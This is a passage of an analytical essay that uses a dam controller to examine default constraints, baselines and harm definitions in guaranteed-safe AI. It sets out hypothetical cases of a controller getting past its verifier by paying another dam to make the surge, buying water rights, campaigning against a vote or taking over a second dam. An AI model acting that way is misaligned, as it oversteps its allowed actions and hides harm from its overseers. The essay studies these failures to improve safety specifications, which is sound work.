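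A default's categories, like its time periods, can be too coarse. DOI forecast that steady flows would make the habitat more stable and increase the number of trout, which aren't native to the river. DOI also expected the flows to slightly reduce the number of humpback chub, a native fish that trout harm and that the agencies are trying to protect. A default that counted all fish together could record this as an improvement.

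Limiting the gates' position at every moment closes the timing gap, as does comparing the gates' movements with the old operator's full record. An uncertainty margin can also help if someone knows how large the ripples are. None of these measures fixes the problem with categories, because that requires the developer to know which kinds of fish compete with each other.

### Harm to people outside the modeled region

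The original dam model includes the flood risk in only one town. Suppose a second town lies further downstream, where another river joins. To keep the first town safe during a storm, the controller might release water early, and that water might reach the second town just as the other river peaks. A wider safety margin for the first town could make this worse, because it requires earlier and larger releases.

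Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy may not cover the second town. Their L attributes are the things one person cares about, and the paper leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. If the designer doesn't care about the second town, the theorem doesn't require its flood risk to stay fixed.

At Glen Canyon, the people affected include those who buy the electricity. DOI forecast that under the steadiest rules, the average household's bill would rise by $0.59 a month in the worst year. The cost to Tribal customers could rise by as much as $2.84 per megawatt-hour, and the effect on them could be up to $1.34 larger than on other customers. DOI concluded that no minority or low-income group would suffer disproportionately high harm. The sums are small, but DOI needed a separate analysis of customers' rates to find the difference between customers, because an analysis of the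 power system's total cost wouldn't have shown it.

Removing trout to protect the chub also causes harm that isn't financial, because it goes against important values of certain Tribes. DOI listed this as an unavoidable adverse impact. It held meetings and workshops with the Tribes while preparing the plan, and these are a more reliable way to learn about such an objection than any measure of flow.

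A limit on the flow itself protects everyone along the river from unusual releases, including people who are not in the model, but it does not protect distant electricity customers. Dalrymple's idea of scoring the system by its worst-off citizen would cover those customers if they were on the list of citizens. Zhang and colleagues' locked features would cover them if someone had included electricity bills and asked the people who pay them. Both methods depend on knowing who is affected. Copying the old operator requires less knowledge because it also reproduces the effects his releases had on people no one has identified, but it protects those people only while their circumstances stay the same.

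### Harm after the guarantee expires

Some damage builds up too slowly to violate a guarantee that covers only a short period. Suppose the spawning beds contain 100 units of gravel, the fish need at least 60, and the controller's releases wash away 3 units a year. A verifier can correctly certify that the beds will be adequate for the next ten years, since 70 units will remain. But the gravel will fall below 60 units in the fourteenth year. A developer who renews the guarantee each decade and allows a loss of up to 30 units from the current level will also approve the second decade, which will end with 40 units.

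The Colorado is losing sand in a similar way. The dam cuts off most of the supply, so DOI expected a net loss under all seven sets of rules. Several would improve on the existing rules by releasing short artificial floods that rebuild more sandbars, but the river would still lose sand. The existing rules also allowed these floods only until 2020, well before the end of the 20-year plan, and DOI expected the sandy areas where people camp to shrink after that.

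A default can close this route by constraining the final state. For example, it might require the controller to leave the river in a condition from which the old operator could carry on indefinitely without losing the fish. Measures of irreversible change can do something similar if they count effects after the contract ends, which an objective with a fixed end date is designed to ignore. Both approaches require the developer to model the slow variable and know how much of it the river can safely lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular reviews assume that the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react, but with gravel, people may not notice that they need to react, even though they have plenty of time.

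### Harm through other power plants

Limiting the dam's releases to 12 units prevents it from releasing the 34 units that the new schedule called for during six hours each day. If customers still want the electricity, another plant has to generate it. Suppose that plant is at a similar dam on a river nobody modeled, which normally releases a steady 10 units. To make up the missing 22 units, it would release 32 for six hours and about 2.7 for the other 18. The limit would then have moved the surge, and the fish deaths it causes, to the second river.

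Whether this moves the harm depends on what the limit is compared with. The old operator never supplied that peak either, so a limit based on his practice doesn't change what the second dam does. The limit moves harm when it cuts back something the first dam was already doing, as at Glen Canyon, or when demand grows and the controller can't help meet it.

Olivares Alveal, Haas and colleagues (2015) tested this in a simulation of Chile's main power grid. They tried 25 combinations of minimum flows and limits on how fast releases may change, each in a dry, a normal and a wet year. Three combinations stood out as efficient, making the flow 28% to 90% less abrupt while raising the grid's costs by less than 2%. Of these three, the one with the highest minimum flow made the flow more abrupt in another river basin, while the other two harmed no other basin. A limit can therefore move harm to another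 river, but a well-chosen one can avoid this, at least in a simulation that covers the other rivers.

At Glen Canyon the replacement comes partly from plants that burn fossil fuels. These are DOI's forecasts for three of the alternatives, compared with the 1996 rules:

| Rules | Largest normal daily swing, in cubic feet per second | Electricity generated | Reliable output at peak times | Greenhouse gas emissions |
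|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser limits | 12,000 | −0.3% | +3.8% | +0.011% |
| DOI's preferred plan | 8,000 | −1.1% | −6.7% | +0.042% |
| Steady flow | almost none | −1.7% | −24.2% | +0.074% |

Steady flow reduces the dam's total output only slightly, but it cuts the power the dam can reliably supply at peak demand by nearly a quarter. The change in emissions is a tiny share of the total, and the limits aren't its only cause, because the plans also differ in how often they send artificial floods around the turbines. Local pollution could still matter to people who live beside a plant that runs more often. Drought provides evidence from actual operation. According to FISHBIO's *how the western drought has increased carbon emissions*, a study of the western United States from 2001 to 2021 found that coal and gas plants ran more in dry months to replace lost hydropower. But drought reduces the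 amount of water available, whereas a limit on swings mainly changes when the dam releases it.

The developer needs a very large model to close this route. The Glen Canyon statement's hydropower appendix describes hourly simulations, covering 20 years, of a grid that stretches from western Canada to Mexico. The simulations had to include plants that utilities would build later, because a dam's customers invest elsewhere when its output becomes less reliable. Haas (2015), in *Grid-wide subdaily hydrologic alteration under massive wind power penetration in Chile*, also calls for a model of every plant on the grid, because more wind power could cause sharper swings at reservoirs. Experts can disagree even about a model of this size. WAPA, the federal agency that sells Glen Canyon's power, wrote its own version of the hydropower section of a later draft statement and submitted it as a more accurate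 replacement. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft plan for the same river, still addresses emissions from replacement power.

Among the defaults, Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of coarse variables come closest to covering other plants without anyone having to think of them, although their maximum formula could miss a single river. Locking every unknown feature works only if the other river is on the list of features, and a margin on the inflow forecast doesn't help.

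An AI controller could also cause the shift deliberately. If it can trade electricity, it could keep its own river between 8 and 12 units and pay the second dam to produce the surge. A verifier that checks only the controller's own releases would find nothing wrong. Restricting the controller's outputs to gate settings rules out that contract and doesn't require a model of the second river. But the restriction doesn't stop the second dam's owner from noticing a high electricity price and opening the gates.

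## When caution stops the system or fixes the future

A stricter default might also hold the controller responsible for the second dam's surge. The controller could comply by never doing anything that moves the electricity price, which probably means not running the dam, or by taking over the second dam and holding its gates still. Joe Collman, the critic who asked Dalrymple about influence on people's minds, described this dilemma in general terms in a 2024 discussion of the position paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. He argued that a system cautious enough to be safe under many possible specifications will probably either do nothing or keep the world on some least-harmful path. He added that such a path might not be good, because safety specifications only describe what to avoid. *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* contains much of the exchange that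 followed.

### Paralysis and lock-in at the dam

In this section, paralysis means the default leaves the system no way to do its job. Lock-in means the system acts, but holds the world to one course that people could otherwise have changed. Collman called both outcomes paralysis, but they do different damage.

Suppose four experts disagree about which flows are safe, and the controller must satisfy them all. The first wants between 8 and 12 units an hour. The second thinks the wells beside the river need at least 10, which leaves 10 to 12. The third allows at most 10 to protect birds that nest on the gravel bars, which leaves only 10. If the fourth allows at most 9, no release is acceptable and the controller cannot act. The share of acceptable plans can shrink quickly as specifications are added. If each of 100 specifications would approve 95% of plans, independently of the others, only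 about 0.6% of plans would satisfy them all.

A worst-case world model can have the same effect. Physics doesn't strictly rule out the random motion of molecules throwing the reservoir over the dam wall. If the model includes this as a possibility without giving it a probability, no controller can pass verification. One reader of Dalrymple's earlier plan noted that it needs enough probability in the model for useful policies to pass, and enough worst-case reasoning to catch harmful ones. The reader thought a toy example should exist if this balance is possible, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had it on his list.

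Lock-in could begin before the fourth expert arrives, when the only acceptable flow is 10. Suppose the controller must make any departure from 10 as unlikely as possible. Even if it sets the gates correctly, the village upstream might irrigate its fields or a new council might vote to remove the dam. A controller with wider powers could buy the village's water rights and campaign against the vote. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same kind of interference when their agent took the sushi off the belt, but here it would extend to everything that might ever disturb the river. A controller that can only move gates could do little of this.

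### Dalrymple's answer on paralysis

Dalrymple replied that the approach was most likely to fail by doing nothing. He also called the agenda itself "de-pessimizing", apparently meaning that the plan, like the systems it would build, puts avoiding the worst outcomes first.

Paralysis is the milder failure if it appears before deployment, because the old operator stays in control. After deployment it can be dangerous, for instance if a storm comes and nobody is allowed to move the gates.

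He also argued that some valuable tasks would survive strict specifications, such as having robots install solar panels. A reviewer of the account by Kolly and Segerie found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and thought a factory was roughly the minimum that useful AI would have to manage. Collman, more generally, didn't think developers could have a system that helps in ways they hadn't considered and also cannot produce harmful output. The dam example partly supports him, because the limit that protects the fishery from surges also forbids the release of 5 units that would save it in a drought.

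### An objective that penalizes lock-in

Dalrymple thought lock-in was possible if designers handled causation or decision theory differently from how he hoped. He pointed out that holding the world to one path makes the future far more predictable than it needs to be to meet a reasonable limit on risk, such as one catastrophe per thousand years. He therefore proposed an objective, the "free energy of the expected future", that penalizes the extra predictability.

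The objective comes from Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, a paper on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats choosing actions as a kind of statistical inference. Their agent tries to make what it predicts match what it desires:

π* = argmin<sub>π</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>[p(o<sub>t:T</sub> | π) ‖ p̃(o<sub>t:T</sub>)]

Here o<sub>t:T</sub> is everything the agent will observe from now, t, to its horizon, T. The first distribution is the forecast if the agent follows policy π, and p̃ is the agent's desired distribution. D<sub>KL</sub> is again the KL divergence, here the average of log<sub>2</sub>(p/p̃), in bits.

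In a complex world this divergence is hard to compute, so Millidge and colleagues derive an upper bound that also includes the hidden states x behind the observations:

FEEF(π) = E[ln (p(o, x | π) / p̃(o, x))]

In a world with only a few possible futures, the agent can calculate the divergence exactly and doesn't need the bound.

Millidge and colleagues take the desired distribution as given. Dalrymple described a version that derives it from a goal, G. In similar notation, his description amounts to

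π* = argmin<sub>π</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>[p(o | do(π)) ‖ p<sub>0</sub>(o | G)]

The term do(π) means that someone intervenes to make the system follow π. The other distribution, p<sub>0</sub>, is the model's forecast of how the world would go otherwise. Running that forecast many times and keeping only the runs that meet the goal gives p<sub>0</sub>(o | G). The system should produce outcomes that look like those runs.

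### Eight futures

Suppose the dam's model covers three yes-or-no questions about the next ten years: whether the town stays dry, whether the village upstream irrigates its fields, and whether woodland replaces the farms in the valley. This gives eight possible futures, and the model assigns each a probability of 1/8. The goal is to keep the town dry, and four of the futures meet it. After filtering, each of those four has a probability of 1/4.

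If the controller forces one dry future, the divergence is log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. If it keeps the town dry and leaves all four dry futures equally likely, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. The 2 bits correspond to the irrigation and woodland questions, which the controller settled although the goal didn't require it. Settling only the irrigation question gives a divergence of 1 bit.

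The penalty comes from the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The entropy is 0 if one future is certain and 2 bits if four are equally likely. The divergence equals the average of −log<sub>2</sub> p̃(o) minus this entropy. The average is 2 bits for every policy that keeps the town dry, so an agent that minimized only this average would have no reason to keep more than one future possible.

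The filter gives floods a probability of 0, so any policy with even the slightest chance of a flood has an infinite divergence. If no controller can rule out floods entirely, every policy's divergence is infinite and the objective can't rank them. The developer could instead allow floods a total probability of 0.1% in the desired distribution. But then a policy that has a 28% chance of a flood and doesn't otherwise narrow the possible futures has a divergence of 1.94 bits, slightly less than the 2.00 bits for forcing a single dry future. The developer would therefore still need a separate hard limit on the risk of a flood.

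### The forecast as a baseline

The forecast p<sub>0</sub> is itself a baseline. In the example it happened to treat all eight futures alike. Suppose the model instead expects irrigation and farming to continue, so that after filtering one dry future has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each. The same choices now have different costs, in bits:

| What the controller does | Equal forecast | Unequal forecast |
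|---|---|---|
| Forces the future with 70% | 2 | 0.51 |
| Forces one of the others | 2 | 3.32 |
| Makes all four equally likely | 0 | 0.62 |
| Matches the filtered forecast | 0 | 0 |

Under the unequal forecast, locking in the expected future incurs a smaller penalty than giving all four futures an equal chance. Because the objective favors staying close to the forecast, it protects people's options only where the forecast already includes them. Someone also has to define "otherwise." If it means leaving the gates alone, most runs in a wet decade may end in a flood, and the filter keeps only the unusually dry ones. The filter keeps many more runs if "otherwise" means following the old operator's practice.

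Filtering can even push the controller to cause effects the goal doesn't need. Irrigation takes water out of the river, so suppose the town stays dry in 90% of runs with irrigation and 30% of runs without it. If half of all runs include irrigation, then 75% of the runs where the town stays dry include it. A controller that could keep the town dry with its gates alone would still have to raise the chance of irrigation from 50% to 75% to get a penalty of 0. If it left the village alone, its penalty would be 0.21 bits.

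Dalrymple had used a more explicit baseline in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), where he wanted to limit how far people's lives could diverge from the status quo. He proposed a world model that is highly uncertain about human decisions and assigns them no probabilities. The system could then not count on steering people successfully, so the most effective way to limit divergence would be not to interfere. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked how Dalrymple would define "divergence". Almost any useful action has unpredictable effects on people's lives, so the definition would have to permit those effects and still forbid propaganda.

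In another comment, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, suggested comparing the system's behavior with the average of all correct behaviors. If four release schedules are correct, always choosing the same one carries a penalty of 2 bits, and picking one at random carries no penalty. This comparison doesn't need a forecast of how the world would otherwise go, but it depends on how the developer counts behaviors. If the list contains 97 trivial variants of one schedule and one version of each of the other three, the first schedule makes up 97% of the average. Dalrymple said he had not worked out all the details.

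### A better future that the model can't recognize

Collman called the penalty on extra facts a "two-edged sword". The specification doesn't capture everything people care about, so it leaves out many facts that they want to be highly likely.

The fishery shows why. Suppose the fish thrive in only one of the four dry futures, because trees shade the river and the village's irrigation happens to keep a side channel wet. That future has a value of 100, and the other three have a value of 10 each. The model has no variable for fish, so it treats all four alike. Leaving them equally likely incurs no penalty and gives an average value of 32.5. Raising the good future's probability to 70%, with 10% for each of the others, increases the average to 73 but incurs a penalty of 0.64 bits. Guaranteeing the good future increases the average to 100 but the penalty to 2 bits, so the controller scores worse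 the more reliably it protects the fishery.

Removing the penalty wouldn't save the fish, though. A controller that doesn't know about them would have no reason to choose the good future, and might lock in a bad one because it earned slightly more. The penalty at least keeps the good future possible, so villagers who know about the fish may be able to bring it about.

But the formula doesn't require anyone to keep that choice. A controller could take the irrigation decision away from the village, toss a coin instead, and still score 0, because the probabilities would be the same. To penalize this, the model would have to record who made the decision.

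Collman also had doubts about limits such as one catastrophe per thousand years. A system can meet such a limit in many ways, and he thought most of them might be highly undesirable. At the dam, all four dry futures meet the limit on floods, but three of them lose most of the river's value.

### Deadlines and what happens after them

Dalrymple proposed time-bounded utility functions as a fail-safe against lock-in. These functions count only what happens before a deadline, so a controller with a one-week objective gains nothing from buying water rights to secure the river's flow in ten years.

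Dalrymple had earlier described a way to make a system shut itself down by a deadline. Suppose the dam's controller can earn at most 1 point an hour for 168 hours, and loses 200 points if it is still running after that. The most it can earn is 168 points, which is less than the penalty, so the best policy always shuts down in time, provided that shutting down is always possible. The deadline arrives whatever the controller does, so there is no shutdown button for it to protect or press. Dalrymple acknowledged that the objective can still reward long-term power-seeking indirectly, for example if someone with longer plans pays the system now for help that will matter later.

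According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple's earlier plan was to run the main system for perhaps a week and its narrow helpers for perhaps a minute. Human operators would then decide whether to redeploy the main system. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding a specification that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

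Collman, who said he hadn't thought about it in detail, asked whether a time limit also removes any guarantee about what happens afterwards. It does at the dam, as with the gravel under the ten-year guarantees, unless the developer adds a condition on the final state. Suppose 10 units an hour flow in and the controller releases 12 for the whole week to earn more. Its releases stay within the usual range, but the reservoir falls from 500 units to 164. If a drought then cuts the inflow to 1 unit an hour, releasing the usual minimum of 8 empties the reservoir in about a day instead of three. A time limit also doesn't prevent damage before the deadline. A week is long enough to dry out the spawning beds, and the operators who decide whether to redeploy the controller may not know that there were fish.

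### Dalrymple's later views

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a 2026 dialogue between Vals and Dalrymple (davidad), Dalrymple discusses fixing the future in place, though he doesn't return to this exchange. He says developers shouldn't give language models values without also giving them a way to reflect on and revise those values, even against the developers' opinions. He also rejects optimizing any single measure of the state of the world. His earlier proposal to score a system by its worst-off citizen seems to use such a measure.

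He now thinks goodness has to do with exploring diverse possible futures and integrating what they contain, which fits his earlier wish to penalize lock-in. But he relies much more on the character of AI systems than he did in 2024. He thinks current models are probably close enough to good values that further self-improvement would bring them closer, though he still considers a 5–8% risk unacceptable. He wants formally verified software and hardware to protect against dangerous systems, and thinks it would be a mistake for recognizably human systems to keep control of most of the future.

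The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening* summarizes his view that the gradual disempowerment of biological humans is inevitable and not necessarily bad. A filter that removes only listed catastrophes would keep that future in the desired distribution unless the list included disempowerment.

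## Is "no change" a neutral default, and who decides it?

A filtered forecast carries forward existing trends, just as a baseline taken from the present carries forward existing conditions. Suppose the power company diverted most of the river decades ago and the old operator maintained the diversion. A controller that copies him will protect what is left of the fishery, but also the diversion.

The case for using the present as a baseline rests on three premises:

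- The present state reflects people's past choices, so its unlisted features tend to be worth keeping.
- A change that someone makes without knowing its effects does harm more often than good.
- A system is responsible for what it changes, not for what it leaves alone.

All three are plausible for a robot in a tidy kitchen. They are less convincing for a river that someone has already damaged.

### Reading preferences from the present state

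*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers what people want from the current state of their surroundings, which reflects their past choices. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot infers that she wants it intact.

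Let f(s) list the features of a state s, such as the number of broken vases, and let θ give the weight that Alice puts on each, so that her reward is θ · f(s). The robot sees only its own starting state, s<sub>0</sub>. It chooses the weights that make this state most likely:

θ* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> ln Σ<sub>τ</sub> p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every history τ that ends in s<sub>0</sub>. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the reward for its task.

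The same reasoning applies to the dam. Suppose an operator who didn't care about fish would have had a 20% chance of wiping them out in any year, and one who did care would have had a 1% chance. The fish would have about a 1% chance of surviving 20 years under the first operator and an 82% chance under the second. If both kinds of operator seemed equally likely at first, the fish being alive after 20 years makes it about 99% likely that this operator cared about them.

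Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small gridworlds:

| Test | Task reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Also avoid breaking a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Harvest apples, though nobody asked | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
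| Give the train a new battery, though the task omits it | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The train example shows most clearly how "no change" can fail as a default. The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. In the last test, the inferring robot knew where Alice had started and that she had no reason to pass the vase, so it could learn nothing from the vase being intact. When it instead considered all her possible starting points, it avoided the vase.

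These are proof-of-concept tests. The robot had an exact model of how its world worked, Shah and colleagues wrote the list of features by hand, and they tuned the balance between the two rewards for every method. A 2021 follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, tries to extend the approach to complex tasks by learning the features.

The algorithm can infer preferences only about features on its list, so it would miss an unlisted fishery. A default constraint needs a stronger version of the premise, that unlisted features are worth keeping because people have probably shaped those to their liking too. But people also value things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action. Similarly, the fish at the dam may have survived only because the turbines run best at 10 units an hour. Their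 survival then wouldn't be evidence of what the operator wanted, even though the fish would still be worth keeping.

The inference can also go wrong in the other direction. Shah points out that a robot arriving the day before Alice moves house may conclude that she likes living among boxes.

The most serious problem is that the method assumes one person shaped the world. At the dam, the company controlled the gates, so after decades of diversion, the state of the river is good evidence of what the company wanted but not of what the people who fish there wanted. The premise is strongest where the people who live with the present state of the world are the ones who shaped it.

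### Blind changes and informed ones

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that a random change to a world that suits people will probably make it worse. How probable this is depends on the size of the change. Suppose people care about n = 100 features, all on the same scale, and the world is D = 10 units from the ideal combination. The chance that a random change of size r brings it closer is roughly

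Φ(−r√n / 2D)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 46% for a change of 0.2 units, 16% for a change of 2, and 0.1% for a change of 6. The biologist Ronald Fisher made a similar argument about mutations in 1930.

A controller's changes aren't random, because it optimizes for profit. Where generating power conflicts with protecting fish, its changes will tend to harm the fish, which strengthens the case for restraining it. But this is no reason to block a change that a biologist proposes after counting the fish. A limit on deviation from the default would block that change as readily as a harmful one of the same size.

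People also tend to favor the status quo more than the evidence warrants. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of the studies they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable service, 60.2% kept it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% kept what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study may have another explanation, but they think the evidence as a whole suggests a widespread bias.

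The reversal test applies to any quantity that could be higher or lower. Someone who thinks an increase would be bad must say whether a decrease would be good. If they think both would be bad, they must explain why the present value is better than nearby ones. *reversal test*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, applies this to lifespan. It says that people who object to longer lives should either accept that shorter ones are desirable or explain why the current length is about right.

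Suppose the diverted river now gets 1 unit of water an hour. Anyone who opposes changing the flow to either 0 or 2 has to explain what is special about 1. The explanation might be that farmers have planted up to the new waterline, or that the remaining fish have adapted to shallow water. Bostrom and Ord agree that people can often meet this challenge. Clarke (2016) argues that there is another way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought.

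The test is also limited because nobody can apply it to a quantity they haven't thought of. If nobody knows that a species of mussel lives in the river, nobody can ask whether it needs more water or less. The argument about blind changes is therefore a reasonable defense of the status quo for features nobody has noticed, but it no longer justifies leaving a feature where it is once someone has noticed it and can measure it.

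### Responsibility for what a system leaves alone

Law and ordinary morality often hold people more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. Applying this distinction to a machine has a practical advantage, because a developer can record everything the controller does but can't list everything it might have done. But the distinction can also excuse bad decisions, such as when someone prefers a harmful result of doing nothing to a less harmful result of acting, which psychologists call omission bias.

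It is hard to distinguish acting from leaving things alone at a dam, because the gates are always in some position. In the five-day drought, releasing the usual minimum of 8 units empties the reservoir and kills the fish. Releasing 5 units would save them, but nobody has tried it.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which demands action against any possible risk, forbids every option, because regulation, delay and inaction all carry risks. People think the principle gives guidance because they overlook some of these risks, often those of continuing as before.

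Sunstein's *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) criticized the idea that leaving things alone is neutral. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Sunstein argued that the Court treated the existing distribution of wealth and rights as natural, so a law that changed it was interference and needed a justification, while leaving it in place needed none. But that distribution was itself partly a product of property and contract law.

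The law also creates the company's share of the river. That share depends on a permit that officials granted and courts enforce, and on a controller that sets the gates every hour to carry out the permit. A controller that keeps 9 units an hour in the company's pipe is taking part in a dispute about the water.

A controller with a three-variable model still should not reallocate a river's water, even if the present division is unjust, because its model leaves out too much and nobody gave it the authority. This argument justifies restraint by the machine but doesn't show that the baseline is fair. It also works only if somebody else can change the baseline.

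### Cohen on existing value

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the status quo without appealing to ignorance. He argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Only a large enough gain can outweigh this reason.

Suppose the company offers to remove the river's native fish and stock a species that anglers value 10% more. A controller that maximizes value would make the swap. Cohen would object that these particular fish matter, not only the amount of value they provide. This objection is also an answer to the reversal test, because someone can oppose replacing the fish with a slightly better or slightly worse species without claiming that the present species is the best possible.

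Cohen did not extend the argument to injustice. An unfair division of the river isn't a valuable thing to conserve, so his argument supports protecting the remaining fish but not holding their water at 1 unit.

### Starting with 1 unit in the river

The case of 10 units of water shared between power (x) and the river (y), worth √x + √y, shows how much depends on the starting point. When the river started with 4 units, holding it there prevented almost the whole loss. Now suppose the company has already taken most of the water, so the starting point is (8, 1), worth 3.83, with 1 unit still unused. The default holds the river at 1 and the controller takes the spare unit for power:

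| Starting point | Value at the start | Result of holding the river fixed | Value afterwards | Share of the shortfall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4.00 | (6, 4) | 4.45 | 5% |
| (8, 1) | 3.83 | (9, 1) | 4.00 | 73% |

The shortfall is the difference between the starting value and 4.47, the value of the best division, (5, 5). When the starting division is (8, 1), the default preserves nearly three quarters of the shortfall.

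The default still has the property Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, that every gain in the controller's objective is a real gain, but it only prevents new losses. A one-sided rule that let the river rise above 1 unit but not fall below it would permit (5, 5). Moving there would still not increase the controller's objective, because the objective doesn't count water in the river. Someone has to add the river to the objective or order the higher flow.

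That person would face a conflict. Suppose the power is worth √x to the company and the river is worth √y to those who fish. If (x, y) changes from (9, 1) to (5, 5), the company loses 0.76 and those who fish gain 1.24.

### The default utility

Under some definitions, the loss that the default preserves doesn't even count as harm. Appendix A of the 2024 position paper takes its definition from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Let u(o) be the utility of an outcome o, from 0 to 1, and let d be the default utility. An event X = x harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

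1. The actual outcome is below the default: u(o) < d.
2. There are an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The default distinguishes harm from a mere failure to benefit. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he might have been, but if the default is having no clubs, Batman hasn't harmed him. If Batman is instead a professional golfer and Robin is his caddy, who has received new clubs every season for years, the default is plausibly a new set, and keeping the clubs does harm him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure is the same each time, and only the default, d, differs.

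At the dam, let the fishery's utility be y/10. The controller keeps the river at 1 unit when it could have released 5, so the actual utility is 0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5. If the default d is the present level of 0.1, the actual outcome isn't below the default and there is no harm. If d is 0.4, from the days when the river received 4 units, the controller harms the fishery every hour. A verifier could prove either "no harm" or a violation for the same river flow, depending on the choice of d.

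The default is supposed to represent what is normal, which most people may well think is 1 unit after 40 years of diversion.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default d. They regard this as a strength, because leaving d open shows exactly what people disagree about. They imagine a hospital whose AI is better than human doctors at reading brain scans but misses one patient's operable tumor. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that its policy is the best available, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Leaving d open does clarify this dispute, but a verifier needs a specific number, and whoever supplies it decides whether the family's comparison or the hospital's applies.

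The list of alternatives also matters. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures Bob. The manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified because the only other option it gave the car was to hit a stationary car, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says the car should have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both the fence and the stationary car. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the manufacturer's argument fails. Similarly, if a dam controller's only options in a drought are 8 units and none, its choice can be defended on the same grounds until someone adds the option of 5.

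*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default utility. It argues that an action can cause an outcome below the default utility without being what we would call harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, someone who takes the default action can never cause harm. They think a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient. At the dam, the default action would be whatever the old operator did, so a controller that copied him in a drought would count as doing no harm, however many fish died.

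### Relicensing a dam

American regulators have had to choose between these baselines for real rivers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses most nonfederal hydropower projects. When a license expires, FERC can compare the river under the proposed new license with the river as it is now, including the dam, or with the river as it would be without a dam.

In *American Rivers v. FERC* (1999), conservation groups challenged new licenses for two hydropower projects on the McKenzie River in Oregon. FERC had used existing conditions as its baseline, but the groups wanted a comparison with the river before the projects. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld FERC's choice. The groups still won protection for fish, because the law gave federal wildlife agencies the power to require fish passages, and the court held that FERC could not reject the ones they had prescribed.

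In 2018, in a second case of the same name, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals threw out a license for dams on the Coosa River in Alabama and Georgia, partly because FERC's environmental review had discounted the damage from decades of earlier operation. FERC could use the river's existing condition as its baseline, but it still had to consider how earlier damage would add to the effects of a new license.

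The older baseline isn't neutral either. If the whole river once flowed past the fishery, the water case began at (0, 10), worth 3.16. That is less than the 3.83 after the diversion and much less than the 4.47 of an even split. Neither the present river nor the original one is the best, so history alone can't settle the choice.

### Who chooses the baseline

A default constraint covers everything that no other rule covers, so whoever chooses its baseline, threshold and exceptions has great influence. At the dam, whoever sets the baseline at 1 unit instead of 4 decides how the river's water is shared. Whoever sets the threshold at 2 instead of 0.5 decides how much more the company may take, and anyone who can grant exceptions can undo either decision.

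Dalrymple and colleagues claim that guaranteed-safe AI makes democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can audit and debate a concrete specification. They note that developers in other safety-critical industries must state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators and the public can then challenge them. They add that proof certificates could help parties who don't trust each other, much as inspections have helped nuclear treaties. For example, two countries that share a river could both check that a controller obeys an agreed limit.

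This is an advantage over a system whose rules nobody outside the company can see, but it is smaller for a default than for an ordinary rule. A resident who reads "flood risk below 0.1%" knows what is at stake, while someone who fishes may not realize that "hourly flow within 2 units of baseline" will determine whether there are fish next year. The developer should therefore publish examples of what the default permits along with the formula. Two countries must also agree on a baseline before they can verify compliance with it, and reaching that agreement is usually the hard part of a water treaty.

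In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), the political scientist Douglas Rae criticized the idea that requiring unanimous agreement for any change protects people from being governed without their consent. If the status quo harms some people, they are living under an arrangement they reject, and a single person who benefits from it can keep it in place.

At the dam, a unanimity rule lets the company veto the move from (9, 1) to (5, 5), even if everyone else supports it. If the river still had 4 units, the same rule would let those who fish veto the diversion. How well the veto protects them depends on how much water the river has when the rule takes effect. Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as more people have a say, for the same reason that few plans satisfy many specifications at once.

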